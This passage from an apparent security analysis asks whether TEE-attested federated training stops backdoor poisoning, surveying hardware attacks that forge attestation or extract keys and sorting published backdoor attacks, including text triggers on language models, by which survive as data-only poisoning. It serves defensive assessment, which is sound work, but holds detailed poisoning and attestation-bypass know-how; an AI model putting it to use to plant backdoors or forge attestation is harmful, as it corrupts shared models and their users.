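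An ASR of exactly zero is surprising on CIFAR-10, where Sentinel's models classified only 63% to 67% of clean images correctly. Ordinary error should have put a few triggered images in the target class. The result is better evidence that the server rejected the tampered updates than that the true ASR was zero.

On a Raspberry Pi 5, recording added between 8.7% and 20.0% to the running time and less than 1% to memory use. MobileNetV3-Small took 18.23 seconds instead of 15.20 for one pass over 256 CIFAR-10 images. The published increase of 18.7% for 128 Fashion-MNIST images is wrong, because the times of 8.20 and 9.37 seconds give 14.3%. The server verified each record in less than 7 milliseconds, so it could check 100 clients in under a second.

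These runs were very short, though. The record for MobileNetV3-Small grew from 29 KB for 64 images to 119 KB for 256. At that rate, the record would reach about 4.6 MB after one pass over 10,000 images, nearly as much as the 6 MB update, and about 23 MB after the five passes used in the simulations.

### Whether Sentinel stops data poisoning

Zhang and colleagues claim that Sentinel mitigates both model and data poisoning. For data poisoning, the claim holds only for changes made after the program has loaded the data, because the server can't tell whether somebody altered the files beforehand (Section 2).

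None of the experiments tested altered files. Two of the four attacks in the evaluation are described as "data-only", which is easy to misread. In software security, a data-only attack changes a program's variables without changing its path through the code. The two attacks replaced the finished update, which is model poisoning as defined in Section 1.

Sentinel also has to trust the privileged software that controls access to memory, because training runs outside the enclave. This assumption is suitable for the attackers Sentinel is designed to stop, but not for a hostile owner. An owner who can install a modified operating system could replace that software, unless the device blocks modified systems from booting.

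### Stolen signing keys

In federated learning, the operator of a client machine may be the attacker, and can physically open the machine. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their TEEs' threat models, and Wombatech (2025) reports that NVIDIA does too. Chuang and colleagues explain that the makers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security.

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Somebody who watches the traffic between processor and memory can recognise repeated values, and in some cases deduce a secret key without breaking the encryption. Researchers watch this traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

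Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that the WireTap attack extracted keys from SGX servers with DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack took less than 45 minutes and that the researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and obtain its secret seed.

Many of the same researchers extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and called the result TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which endorses the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports, from machines that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no TEE protection. They estimate that a hobbyist could build the equipment for under $1,000. Published estimates of how long the attack takes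 range from three to about fifteen minutes.

They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the work unprotected, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. A server that accepts GPU training therefore needs proof that the GPU is attached to the protected virtual machine. This proof fails if the attacker can forge the virtual machine's report.

Researchers have extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These keys are different from AMD's own attestation key, but extracting them could still be enough for an attack on federated learning. If the training program creates a key at the start and uses it to sign later updates, an attacker who extracts that key can sign forged updates while the original attestation report remains genuine.

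### Changes to a running enclave

Other attacks change the program after it has been measured, so the attestation report is still genuine. Battering RAM uses an interposer that passes the first checks and then redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says it works on both Intel and AMD servers without leaving a trace. Intel acknowledges that it gives read and write access to memory protected by SGX. An attacker with such access could in principle change a model's parameters during training, and the enclave would sign the result.

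Several attacks on AMD SEV-SNP published in 2026 need no interposer. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes a flaw that threatens the integrity of protected virtual machines on five generations of processors. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) uses software alone to read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack requires malicious motherboard firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted, according to Tom's Hardware. *BreakFAST* (2026) and *Staleus* (2026) exploit other weaknesses around AMD's security processor. The *BreakFAST* project page describes forging a report and switching a protected machine into debug mode.

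The Hacker News reported two more attacks in the autumn. DDRop makes memory silently discard new data, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Mior lets a malicious host change a virtual machine's memory and fake its signed report. The attacker must control both the host's firmware and its virtualisation software, as a client's owner normally does.

| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
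|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 | Keys that sign SGX reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and program keys on AMD |
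| StackWarp (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Administrator control of the host | Changes to a running program |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's firmware and software | Access to protected memory, forged reports |
| BreakFAST (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Control of the host | Forged reports, debug mode |
| Staleus (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the virtualisation software | Access to protected memory |
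| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the host, under $200 | Old data in place of new |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's firmware and virtualisation software | Changes to memory, forged reports |

As noted in Section 2, malware can't attach probes to the memory, but malware with deep enough control of a computer might, like the computer's owner, exploit some of these software flaws.

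### Patches, revocation and location

Chip makers can often repair the flaws that software exploits. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists mitigations for StackWarp, and The Hacker News reports fixes for Mior, with firmware for server makers due in December 2026. A patch helps only if the verifier checks the firmware version in each attestation report and rejects clients that haven't updated, including honest ones.

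The interposer attacks are harder to fix. Intel keeps such attacks out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption through an update to the processor's internal software. Intel says an integrity mode on some newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) or for a related attack (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*). Being out of scope doesn't always rule out a fix, since AMD provides one for a different attack that needs physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

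A manufacturer can also revoke a stolen key. After the TEE.fail researchers set up an automated service that produced fake reports with a genuine SGX key, Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025 and warned that verifiers with an old copy would keep accepting the fakes. Revocation also depends on somebody discovering the theft. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that an attacker could extract a key from a processor months or years before its new owner installs it. A consortium that buys second-hand servers can't rule this out by locking the server room afterwards.

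Chuang and colleagues describe a different remedy, which is to accept only processors in known, physically secure places. Intel is preparing a scheme that lets a machine's operator sign a statement confirming that the operator controls a particular processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the scheme is optional and that its tools haven't shipped.

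In federated learning, the value of a signed statement about who controls a server depends on who signs it. A hospital's statement that it controls its own server doesn't exclude a malicious hospital. If a cloud company runs the hospital's enclave in its own data centre and signs the statement, the hospital's staff can't attach an interposer, but the other members must trust the cloud company and the hospital has to send it encrypted patient data. Neither arrangement is possible when clients train on phones that their owners carry.

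### Replay and rollback

A fresh challenge prevents a client from resending an old update, but the enclave may also need to keep information between rounds. It loses its working memory when it stops, so it has to encrypt the information and store it on the owner's disk, which is called sealing. The owner can't read or edit a sealed file but can replace it with an older copy, which is called a rollback attack.

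An enclave might seal a fingerprint of the client's dataset in the first round and reject any other dataset later. An owner who restores the disk to its state before the first round could register a different dataset. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* notes that SGX once had a built-in counter that could help detect old files, but it is now deprecated. An external security chip could provide the counter instead, but the attacker may trick the enclave into using a chip in another machine.

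*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a server-side rollback attack, in which a malicious operator returns the server's enclave to an earlier state and reselects clients until it gets the group it wants. The threat model here excludes that operator, but a malicious client could use the same weakness.

If the server is faithful, the simplest solution is for it to keep the record, storing each client's data fingerprint and accepting only one update per challenge. The server still can't count training runs whose results the client never sends. This gap hardly matters if the client can read the global model, because the client's owner can do trial runs outside the enclave anyway. It matters more if the enclave hides the model and reveals only the finished update.

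### Devices without a TEE

A large fleet will probably include devices that can't attest their training. If the server treats their updates the same as attested ones, attestation gives almost no protection, because an attacker can claim to have one of these devices.

Excluding those devices closes this gap but may make the model worse for their users, who may differ from people with newer phones. Alternatively, the server can accept unattested updates but limit their influence. If it shrinks each unattested update to a length of at most *C* and gives these clients a combined weight of $\beta$, then

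$$\left\|\sum_{k \in U} p_k\Delta_k\right\| \leq \beta C$$

where *U* is the set of unattested clients and $p_k$ the weight of client *k*. With a combined weight of 5%, they can move the global model by at most one-twentieth of the permitted length in any round. This prevents a single enormous update from replacing the model, but doesn't prevent small malicious updates from accumulating over many rounds.

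The server also has to decide which kinds of TEE to accept, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. If a system meant for phones also accepts attestation reports from Intel servers, an attacker who can't break a phone's TEE can use a stolen Intel key instead.

### What one extracted key gives an attacker

An attacker who extracts a client's attestation key can forge that client's updates. This makes model replacement possible again, even though the other clients' enclaves still work.

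An attacker with one extracted key may also be able to add fake clients. Suppose ten companies train a model together and the server accepts any number of valid reports signed under the same key. One company could add ten fake clients and send 11 of the 20 updates. The server can prevent this by tying each client to one processor's certificate and accepting one update per processor in each round. The attacker would then need a separate key for each additional client, although the same interposer could help extract those keys.

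An attack that alters a running enclave is less portable, because the attacker needs the compromised machine each time. The result for that client can still be just as bad, because the enclave signs whatever update the altered program produces.

An assessor should estimate the damage twice, once with every malicious client limited to data poisoning and once with at least one able to forge updates. Published attacks make the second case realistic for a consortium whose members own the servers they train on, so the aggregation server should keep limiting the size of updates, including attested ones.

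## Sorting known backdoor attacks by what they need from the client

In most published backdoor attacks on federated learning, the attacker can change the training program as well as the data, so the reported success rates may not apply to attested training. An assessor first has to find out how much of each attack a malicious client could still carry out.

### The test

Does the attack need anything besides altered inputs and labels? In the notation of Section 1, an attack passes the test if the agreed program $F$, unmodified, would produce the attacker's update from some dataset $D'$:

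$$\Delta_{\text{attack}} = F(w_t, D')$$

The easiest way to apply the test is to compare the malicious client's code with the honest client's, line by line. The enclave doesn't prevent differences that come before the program loads its data, so the attacker can still paste in triggers, change labels, copy examples, or spend hours on another computer searching for a better trigger. After that point, the enclave runs only the agreed program, so the attacker can't change the loss function, the gradients, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, or the finished update.

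An attack that fails the test usually still contains poisoned data, so the attacker can nearly always fall back on plain data poisoning.

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran published attacks and defences under one common setup, in which malicious clients put exactly 20 poisoned images into every batch of 64. If the enclave shuffles the data, the attacker can't fix the number of poisoned images per batch, but can get similar batches by poisoning 31% of the dataset. With a dataset of 500 images, about two-thirds of the full batches would contain between 17 and 23 poisoned ones.

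When the attacker adds the trigger also matters. A training program often rescales an image's pixel values after loading it. Dao and colleagues found that most attack implementations add the trigger after this rescaling. One used values that they consider impossible for a real input, and the attack became much less effective once they corrected the mistake. In attested training, the rescaling happens inside the enclave, so the trigger has to fit in an ordinary image file and survive the program's later processing, such as cropping.

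### Attacks that rely on a forbidden step

Model replacement fails because its last step multiplies the finished update by $\gamma = N/\eta$. An attacker who doesn't know $N$ or $\eta$ can find a workable factor by raising it each round and checking the backdoor's accuracy.

The attack also uses different training settings from honest clients. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had malicious clients train for six passes over their data, compared with two for honest clients. The malicious clients started at half the honest learning rate and divided it by ten every two passes. A low rate keeps the backdoored model close to the global model, which helps the backdoor last. An enclave that fixes the training settings also prevents these changes.

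Constrain-and-scale adds a way to avoid detection. The attacker replaces the ordinary loss with

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error on clean and poisoned examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server's anomaly detector, for example by its distance from the global model. A smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on looking normal. The attacker then scales up the update, so the attack needs both a different loss and a forged update. A simpler version, train-and-scale, keeps the ordinary loss and enlarges the update to the biggest size the detector allows, so it fails inside a trusted execution environment only because of the scaling.

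Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the other way and keeps the update small. The attacker chooses a maximum distance $\varepsilon$ from the global model. Whenever training takes the local model $w$ further away than that, the attacker pulls it back:

$$w \leftarrow w_t + \varepsilon\,\frac{w - w_t}{\|w - w_t\|}$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps the malicious update small enough to pass a server's size limit. The agreed program doesn't contain this projection step. An attacker who controls only the data can often get a smaller update by poisoning fewer examples, but this weakens the backdoor. Researchers also use PGD to optimise the pixels of a trigger, which changes only the data and can be done outside the enclave.

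Neurotoxin is meant to make backdoors last. It confines the malicious update to parameters that honest clients rarely change, so that later honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. To do this, the attacker applies a mask that removes the gradient for all other parameters, which can't be done inside the enclave. The attacker might find, through trial runs, a dataset whose update falls mostly on the same parameters, but ordinary training on an image changes a great many parameters at once. Chameleon, another attack designed for durability, fails the test because it uses a contrastive loss, which moves the model's internal representations of selected images closer together or further apart.

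Without these techniques, an attacker may do almost as well if the server has no defences. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared them with plain poisoning in a system of 100 clients, one of them malicious. The server picked ten clients per round, so the attacker took part about ten times during the 100 rounds of the attack. On CIFAR-10, plain poisoning reached an ASR of 67.0%, PGD 67.3% and Neurotoxin 63.8%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 71.3%, 77.7% and 74.7%. ASR was measured at the end of the attack, so these results don't show whether Neurotoxin's backdoors last longer afterwards.

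CerP combines an optimised trigger with extra loss terms that keep each malicious model close to the global model and make colluding clients' models less alike, so that they are harder to pick out as a group. An attested client can use the trigger but not the extra loss terms.

In CollaPois, the malicious clients don't train at all during the rounds. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, describe an attacker who trains one backdoored model *X* in advance and gives it to every malicious client. In each round, the client sends

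$$\Delta_k = \psi\,(X - w_t)$$

where $\psi$ is a random number, between 0.9 and 1 in the main experiments, that makes the malicious updates harder to recognise. All of these updates point towards *X*, while honest updates point in many directions because honest clients have different data. The formula produces the update without any training on the client's data, so attested training excludes it.

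Lai and colleagues report that CollaPois has a 25.56% higher success rate than plain data poisoning on a text-sentiment task when 1% of 5,600 clients are malicious. They explain that ordinary malicious updates scatter as much as honest ones because each malicious client trains on its own data. An attacker who can change only the training data could reduce this scatter by loading the same poisoned dataset on every malicious client. That might recover some of CollaPois's advantage, but their comparison doesn't show how much.

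SPA replaces the ordinary classification loss with one based on features, the list of numbers a neural network computes from each image before its final layer. This loss trains the malicious model to give triggered images features similar to those of the target class, without directly training it to output the target label. SPA measures the difference with the sliced-Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of points by projecting them onto many random lines. A second term keeps the features of clean images close to those the global model produces.

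However, SPA also searches for a trigger that already pushes the global model towards the target class, and the attacker can do this outside the enclave. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, SPA reached 99.9%, while A3FL, which also optimises its trigger but keeps supervised training, reached 98.9%. Much of SPA's advantage over plain poisoning may therefore come from its trigger search, which attested training allows. Section 6 covers such triggers.

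*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) presents SABLE, the newest attack to fail the test. SABLE uses realistic triggers, such as sunglasses on a face or a small blue hat above a stop sign, which an image-editing model adds to the images. The malicious client then trains with two extra loss terms. One pushes apart the features of the clean and triggered versions of the same image, and the other penalises distance from the global model. SABLE also uses a variation on Neurotoxin's mask that weakens changes to the parameters that matter most for clean images. A client can still supply the edited images to an enclave as training data, but it can't add the loss terms or the mask to the training that runs there.

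### What model replacement added in 2018

The figures in Section 1, 8 malicious clients for model replacement and 400 for data poisoning, come from the introduction to Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2018 paper. In the paper's detailed results, model replacement needed 0.01% of participants to reach 50% average backdoor accuracy, and data poisoning needed 2.5%. The experiment had 83,293 participants, so those percentages are about 8 and 2,080 clients, a ratio of about 250 rather than 50. Because the two data poisoning figures differ by a factor of five, the comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap between the attacks.

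On CIFAR-10, model replacement by an attacker controlling 1% of the participants worked as well as data poisoning by one controlling 20%. With a single malicious client in a single round, data poisoning didn't plant the backdoor.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of scaling. In the word-prediction attack, for example, the malicious client calculated the loss only on the last word of the trigger sentence. The ordinary program calculates it on every word in a sequence of 64, so the attacker's chosen word would have much less influence. A data-only attacker could partly make up for this by filling the sequence with a dozen copies of a five-word trigger sentence.

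The server's settings on CIFAR-10 also slowed data poisoning. Each round, the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten clients' models. Unlike model replacement, data poisoning couldn't compensate for this with a larger scaling factor, and the experiment lasted only 100 rounds. Dao and colleagues later found that a low server learning rate slows a fixed-trigger attack but also makes the backdoor last longer after the attack stops.

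Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to plant a pixel trigger by data poisoning, but the backdoor accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of chance. Zhu and colleagues reached 67.0% with plain poisoning and one malicious client in 100, so that failure was not a general limit on data-only attacks.

### Triggers that need only data

A fixed pixel trigger, such as the yellow square in Section 1, passes the whole test. *BackFed* is more useful than the original papers for estimating how well such triggers work, because Dao and colleagues tested several kinds under the same conditions.

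The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients, 30 per round. Each FEMNIST client holds one writer's characters. In both cases, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and the server weighted all clients equally. The attack began after the global model had stopped improving and lasted 300 rounds. The ASR below is the average over the last 30 attack rounds under FedAvg. Training continued for 300 rounds after the attack stopped, and lifespan is the number of those rounds for which the ASR stayed above 50%.

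| Trigger | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: ASR | FEMNIST: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58.2% | 263 rounds | 65.2% | 48 rounds |
| Edge-case examples | 46.6% | 0 rounds | 91.6% | 198 rounds |
| Distributed pattern | 37.8% | 0 rounds | 0.2% | 0 rounds |

For comparison, model replacement with the fixed pattern reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 when all the malicious clients took part in a single round. An attacker who can't use scaling therefore needs many rounds and, in this setup, ends up with a less reliable backdoor. But 58.2% would still count as a success under the 50% threshold in Section 2 if clean accuracy held up.

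Dao and colleagues let their attacker change the learning rate and the number of passes, as well as compose each batch, so these figures don't measure attested training. An assessor who wants numbers for a real system should repeat the tests with the enclave's fixed settings on every client.

#### Edge-case examples

Hongyi Wang and colleagues proposed edge-case attacks in 2020. The attacker mislabels a rare kind of input instead of adding a pattern. In the sign detector from Section 1, this could be an old stop sign design that appears in almost no other client's photographs, so few honest examples teach the model the correct label. Wang and colleagues also combined these examples with PGD, which the enclave excludes, but the examples themselves are ordinary data.

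Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than fixed patterns because the model doesn't have to memorise an artificial pattern that clean training can wear away. The FEMNIST lifespans support this, but the CIFAR-10 lifespans don't. Lifespan is an unfair measure on CIFAR-10, though, because the edge-case attack was already below the 50% threshold on average when the attack ended.

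Edge-case attacks are also limited to the rare inputs they cover, whereas an attacker who uses a yellow square as a trigger can paste it onto any sign. The ASR doesn't show this limit, since a 91.6% success rate on unusual characters doesn't measure how the backdoor affects ordinary ones.

#### The distributed trigger

In the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, the attacker divides one pattern among several malicious clients. One client might paste the top left corner of the yellow square onto its images and another the bottom right corner. At test time, the attacker uses the whole square. Without the scaling used in single-round versions, the attack requires only data poisoning.

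In the original experiments, DBA was stronger than a trigger shared by every malicious client. In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues found the opposite when they kept the total number of trigger pixels the same for both attacks. They attribute the difference to which clients took part in each round. In the original experiments, the malicious clients took part in the same rounds, so the model learned all the trigger fragments together. In *BackFed*, the server selected clients at random, so a round might include only some of the fragments. When Dao and colleagues recreated the original conditions, DBA became more successful and lasted longer.

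An assessor therefore shouldn't dismiss DBA because of its 0.2% result on FEMNIST. DBA suits settings where every client takes part in every round, as may happen in a consortium of ten banks. It needs at least two malicious members, though, whereas one bank can use a fixed trigger alone.

#### Semantic backdoors

A semantic backdoor also passes the test if the attacker plants it by mislabelling examples and leaves out the scaling. Bagdasaryan and colleagues labelled three kinds of car as birds, using the few examples in CIFAR-10 of green cars (30 pictures), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of striped walls (12). For each kind, they kept three pictures for testing and made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them, so the near-100% accuracy of model replacement was measured on very few different scenes.

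The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars look more like other clients' images, whose correct labels gradually overwrite the backdoor. In word prediction, unusual trigger sentences also lasted longer. About 94% of that model's parameters belong to individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own text, so few other clients change the parameters that support a rare trigger sentence. This applies whether the attacker planted the backdoor by scaling or by data alone.

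The comparison attack in Herath and colleagues' experiments gives more direct evidence for realistic triggers. It trains on a mixture of clean and triggered images, with no scaling and none of SABLE's extra loss terms. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Each malicious client held 300 images of faces with added sunglasses, labelled as having black hair. Under FedAvg, the comparison attack reached 77.2% on ResNet-18 and 91.6% on VGG-16, compared with 81.3% and 91.7% for SABLE.

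SABLE's forbidden steps therefore added little against plain averaging. They mattered more when the server used MultiKrum, which averages only the updates closest to the others. In that setting, with ResNet-18, the comparison attack succeeded 52.1% of the time and SABLE 84.5%. However, a quarter of the clients were malicious, and the task had only four hair colours. A model without the backdoor would also classify some of the edited faces as having black hair, so part of each success rate may be ordinary error.

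#### Language models

Text can carry triggers as easily as images can. Dao and colleagues tested attacks on a next-word predictor and on ALBERT, a small pre-trained language model that clients fine-tuned to tell positive tweets from negative ones. The attacker added a fixed sentence to the start of tweets and changed their labels to "positive". For next-word prediction, the attacker ended sequences with a sentence about pasta whose last word was the target. The ASR stayed above 95% during the 200 rounds of the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards.

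An attested client could use the poisoned text but couldn't carry out the model replacement used in these tests. The tests therefore don't show how well data poisoning alone works on fine-tuned language models. An assessor of a system that fine-tunes one shouldn't treat the 95% as an estimate for attested clients, or assume that preventing clients from scaling their updates protects the system.

### Attacks that use a different setting

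Some attacks use parts of a federated system that ordinary training doesn't have. BadFU (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) exploits machine unlearning, which removes the influence of selected examples from a trained model. A system might offer unlearning because people can have a legal right to have their data deleted.

The malicious client adds two sets of images to its normal data. The backdoor images have the trigger and the target label. The camouflage images have the same trigger but keep their correct labels, so they teach the model to ignore the trigger. While both sets are present, their effects largely cancel out. After training, the client asks the server to delete the camouflage images, and the backdoor appears.

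Lu and colleagues used five clients, one of them malicious, and assumed that most of the malicious client's data belonged to the target class. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ASR was 21.6% before the camouflage images were deleted and 99.3% after the clients retrained the model without them. Main-task accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 83.9%. When an honest client requested deletion, the backdoor didn't activate and the ASR fell to 10.2%.

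Retraining takes a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues also tested FedEraser, which approximates it by adjusting stored updates. FedEraser raised the ASR to 90.8% with ResNet-18 and 49.2% with VGG-16 (the second figure is from the paper's table, but its text gives 65%). Approximate unlearning may therefore activate the backdoor less completely. The camouflage worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the ASR was 39.6% before deletion when the two sets were the same size. Doubling the number of camouflage images reduced this to 26.8%, and retraining still raised it to 99.2%.

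Attested training should not block any of the malicious client's steps in BadFU. The enclave accepts both sets of images as data and trains on them with the agreed program. The deletion request is genuine because the client did train on the images it wants to remove. The enclaves then retrain correctly on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning methods may require a client to do extra calculations, which the measured program would have to include, but BadFU doesn't need to falsify them.

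Retraining without the camouflage images is plain data poisoning, so the 99.3% also shows how effective a fixed pixel trigger can be when one client in five uses it throughout training. That share is much larger than in *BackFed*, and Lu and colleagues expect the attack to be harder with many clients who take part only occasionally.

BadFU also complicates the idea of fixing a client's dataset in advance. The only change it needs is a deletion, so it can still work if the server forbids all other changes but honours deletion requests.

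In federated transfer learning, the server first trains most of the network on public data, and the clients then train only the last layers. The layers that detect patterns no longer change, so training on poisoned images can't make the network detect a new pattern. In FB-FTL, an attack designed for this setting, the attacker looks for the part of the image where a trigger would have the most effect and builds the trigger from compressed information about the target class. The attacker can do both before training and then needs only to alter images and labels, so attested training wouldn't stop the attack.

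### The attacks sorted

The table lists an attack as ruled out if a forbidden step distinguishes it from plain data poisoning. It lists an attack as surviving but weakened if the trigger distinguishes it and the forbidden step only made it stronger.

| Attack | What it needs besides altered inputs and labels | Under attested training | What the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Scaling of the finished update, different training settings | Ruled out | The poisoned data |
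| Constrain-and-scale | A different loss, then scaling | Ruled out | The poisoned data |
| PGD on the model | Pulling the model back during training | Ruled out | The poisoned data, with a lower poison rate for a smaller update |
| Neurotoxin | A mask on the gradients | Ruled out | The poisoned data |
| Chameleon | A contrastive loss | Ruled out | The poisoned data |
| CerP | Extra loss terms | Ruled out | The optimised trigger |
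| CollaPois | An update calculated without training | Ruled out | The poisoned data, shared among malicious clients |
| SPA | A loss based on features | Ruled out | The optimised trigger |
| SABLE | Extra loss terms and a mask | Ruled out | The edited images |
| Fixed pixel trigger | Nothing | Survives whole | Everything |
| Edge-case examples, data-only version | Nothing | Survives whole | Everything |
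| BadFU | A deletion request that the server honours | Survives whole | Everything |
| FB-FTL | Nothing, by its design | Survives whole | Everything |
| Semantic backdoor, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Scaling, for its published strength | Survives weakened | The mislabelled examples |
| DBA | Scaling, in its single-round version | Survives weakened | The trigger fragments, best when malicious clients take part together |

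## Estimating how far poisoned data can move the shared model

Suppose each round has 50 equally weighted clients, and an attacker controls two of them. The two malicious updates make up 4% of the average. If both clients could multiply their updates by 25, their combined contribution would rise to 2 × 25/50 = 1, and the global model would move as far as one whole malicious update. Attested training prevents the clients from scaling their updates by 25 or any larger factor.

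However, the 4% applies to a single round, and training goes on for many. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it doesn't even stop once the model has converged, because clients keep updating a deployed model. How much of a backdoor builds up depends on how fast honest training erases it, which a deliberately crude model can illustrate. Let $z$ be how much of the backdoor the global model has learned, from 0 to 1. In each round, a malicious client's training closes a fraction $s$ of the gap to 1, and an honest client's training removes a fraction $r$ of whatever is there. If the malicious clients' share of the average is $\alpha$, then

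$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \alpha s(1-z_t) - (1-\alpha)\,r z_t, \qquad z^* = \frac{\alpha s}{\alpha s + (1-\alpha) r}$$

where $z^*$ is the level at which $z$ settles. With $\alpha$ = 4%, it settles at 4% if honest clients erase the backdoor as fast as malicious clients teach it. If they erase it at a tenth of that speed, it settles at 29%, and at a hundredth, 81%.

The sketch is a simplification, since real networks don't learn a backdoor along a single line and $z$ isn't the ASR. But it shows why a 4% share needn't mean a 4% effect, and why rare inputs, which few honest clients' data correct, suit attackers who can't scale up their updates. The attacker does have to wait about 28 rounds to get halfway to the final level when $s$ = 0.5 and $r$ = 0.005.

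### More data, more weight

If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the attacker can raise $\alpha$. Let each of the $m$ malicious clients hold $c$ times as much data as each of the other $N-m$ clients:

$$\alpha = \frac{mc}{mc + N - m}$$

If two of 50 clients are malicious and each has ten times the normal amount of data, together they account for 20/68, or 29%, of the weight in the average. To account for half, each would need 24 times the normal amount.

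Giving malicious clients ten times as much data produces the same ratio of malicious to honest contributions as scaling their updates by ten, 20 to 48. But the aggregation weights always add up to one, so extra data increases the malicious share only by reducing the honest clients' share, and the malicious share cannot exceed 100%. Scaling adds to the total instead and has no upper limit.

Clients can misstate their example counts. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) mentions this problem, and *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) develops it into a "weight attack" with two versions. In one, a client with very little data claims a normal amount. In the other, a client inflates its count, as in Section 1. An enclave that counts the examples itself prevents both, but a client can still pad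 its data with copies (Section 2).

Copying data does not increase a client's weight if the server ignores data counts. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), existing robust aggregation methods typically ignore these counts and give equal weight to every client that passes their filter.

Even with equal weights, copies can make an update longer. A training program with a fixed number of passes $E$ and a fixed batch size $B$ takes

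$$K = E\left\lceil \frac{n}{B} \right\rceil$$

steps on $n$ examples. With two passes and batches of 50, that is 40 steps for 1,000 photographs and 400 for 10,000. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) notes the same link between local data and the number of steps. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can't produce an update longer than $\eta K G$, so ten times as much data raises this ceiling tenfold.

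In the example, if 29% of the updates were ten times as long, they would move the global model by 2.9 ordinary update lengths, more than the 25-fold scaling did. This figure is derived from the training rule, not measured. The true gain should be much smaller, because successive steps don't all point the same way and because the poisoned images produce almost no gradient once the local model confidently gives them their target label.

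The copies also let the attacker increase the effective number of training passes, which Section 4 treated as fixed. Training twice on three copies of every photograph is nearly the same as training six times on one copy. An attested client could therefore approximate the extra passes in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack by duplicating files, but this would not reproduce the attack's lower learning rate.

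### Turning a forged update into data

Extra data imitates scaling, which is only one kind of forgery. For some simple models, data can imitate nearly any forgery that an attacker keeps up until training settles. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves this for models with a convex loss, meaning one without separate valleys where training could get stuck. The proof covers linear and logistic regression but not deep neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

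In their setting, every client $n$ has a local model $\theta_n$ of its own, and the server has a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$$

The first sum fits each local model to its client's data, and the second pulls the local and global models together. As $\lambda$ grows, the setting approaches ordinary federated learning with one shared model.

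Suppose a client can steer the global model to any given target model, such as one with a backdoor, by sending forged gradients that converge to a fixed value. By the theorem, there is then a dataset that would bring the global model as close to the target as desired. The converse also holds. The proof assumes convexity, a constant learning rate, and that a client that supplies enough honest data ends up with the local model those data describe, whatever other clients submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the last assumption holds for linear and logistic regression in their setting.

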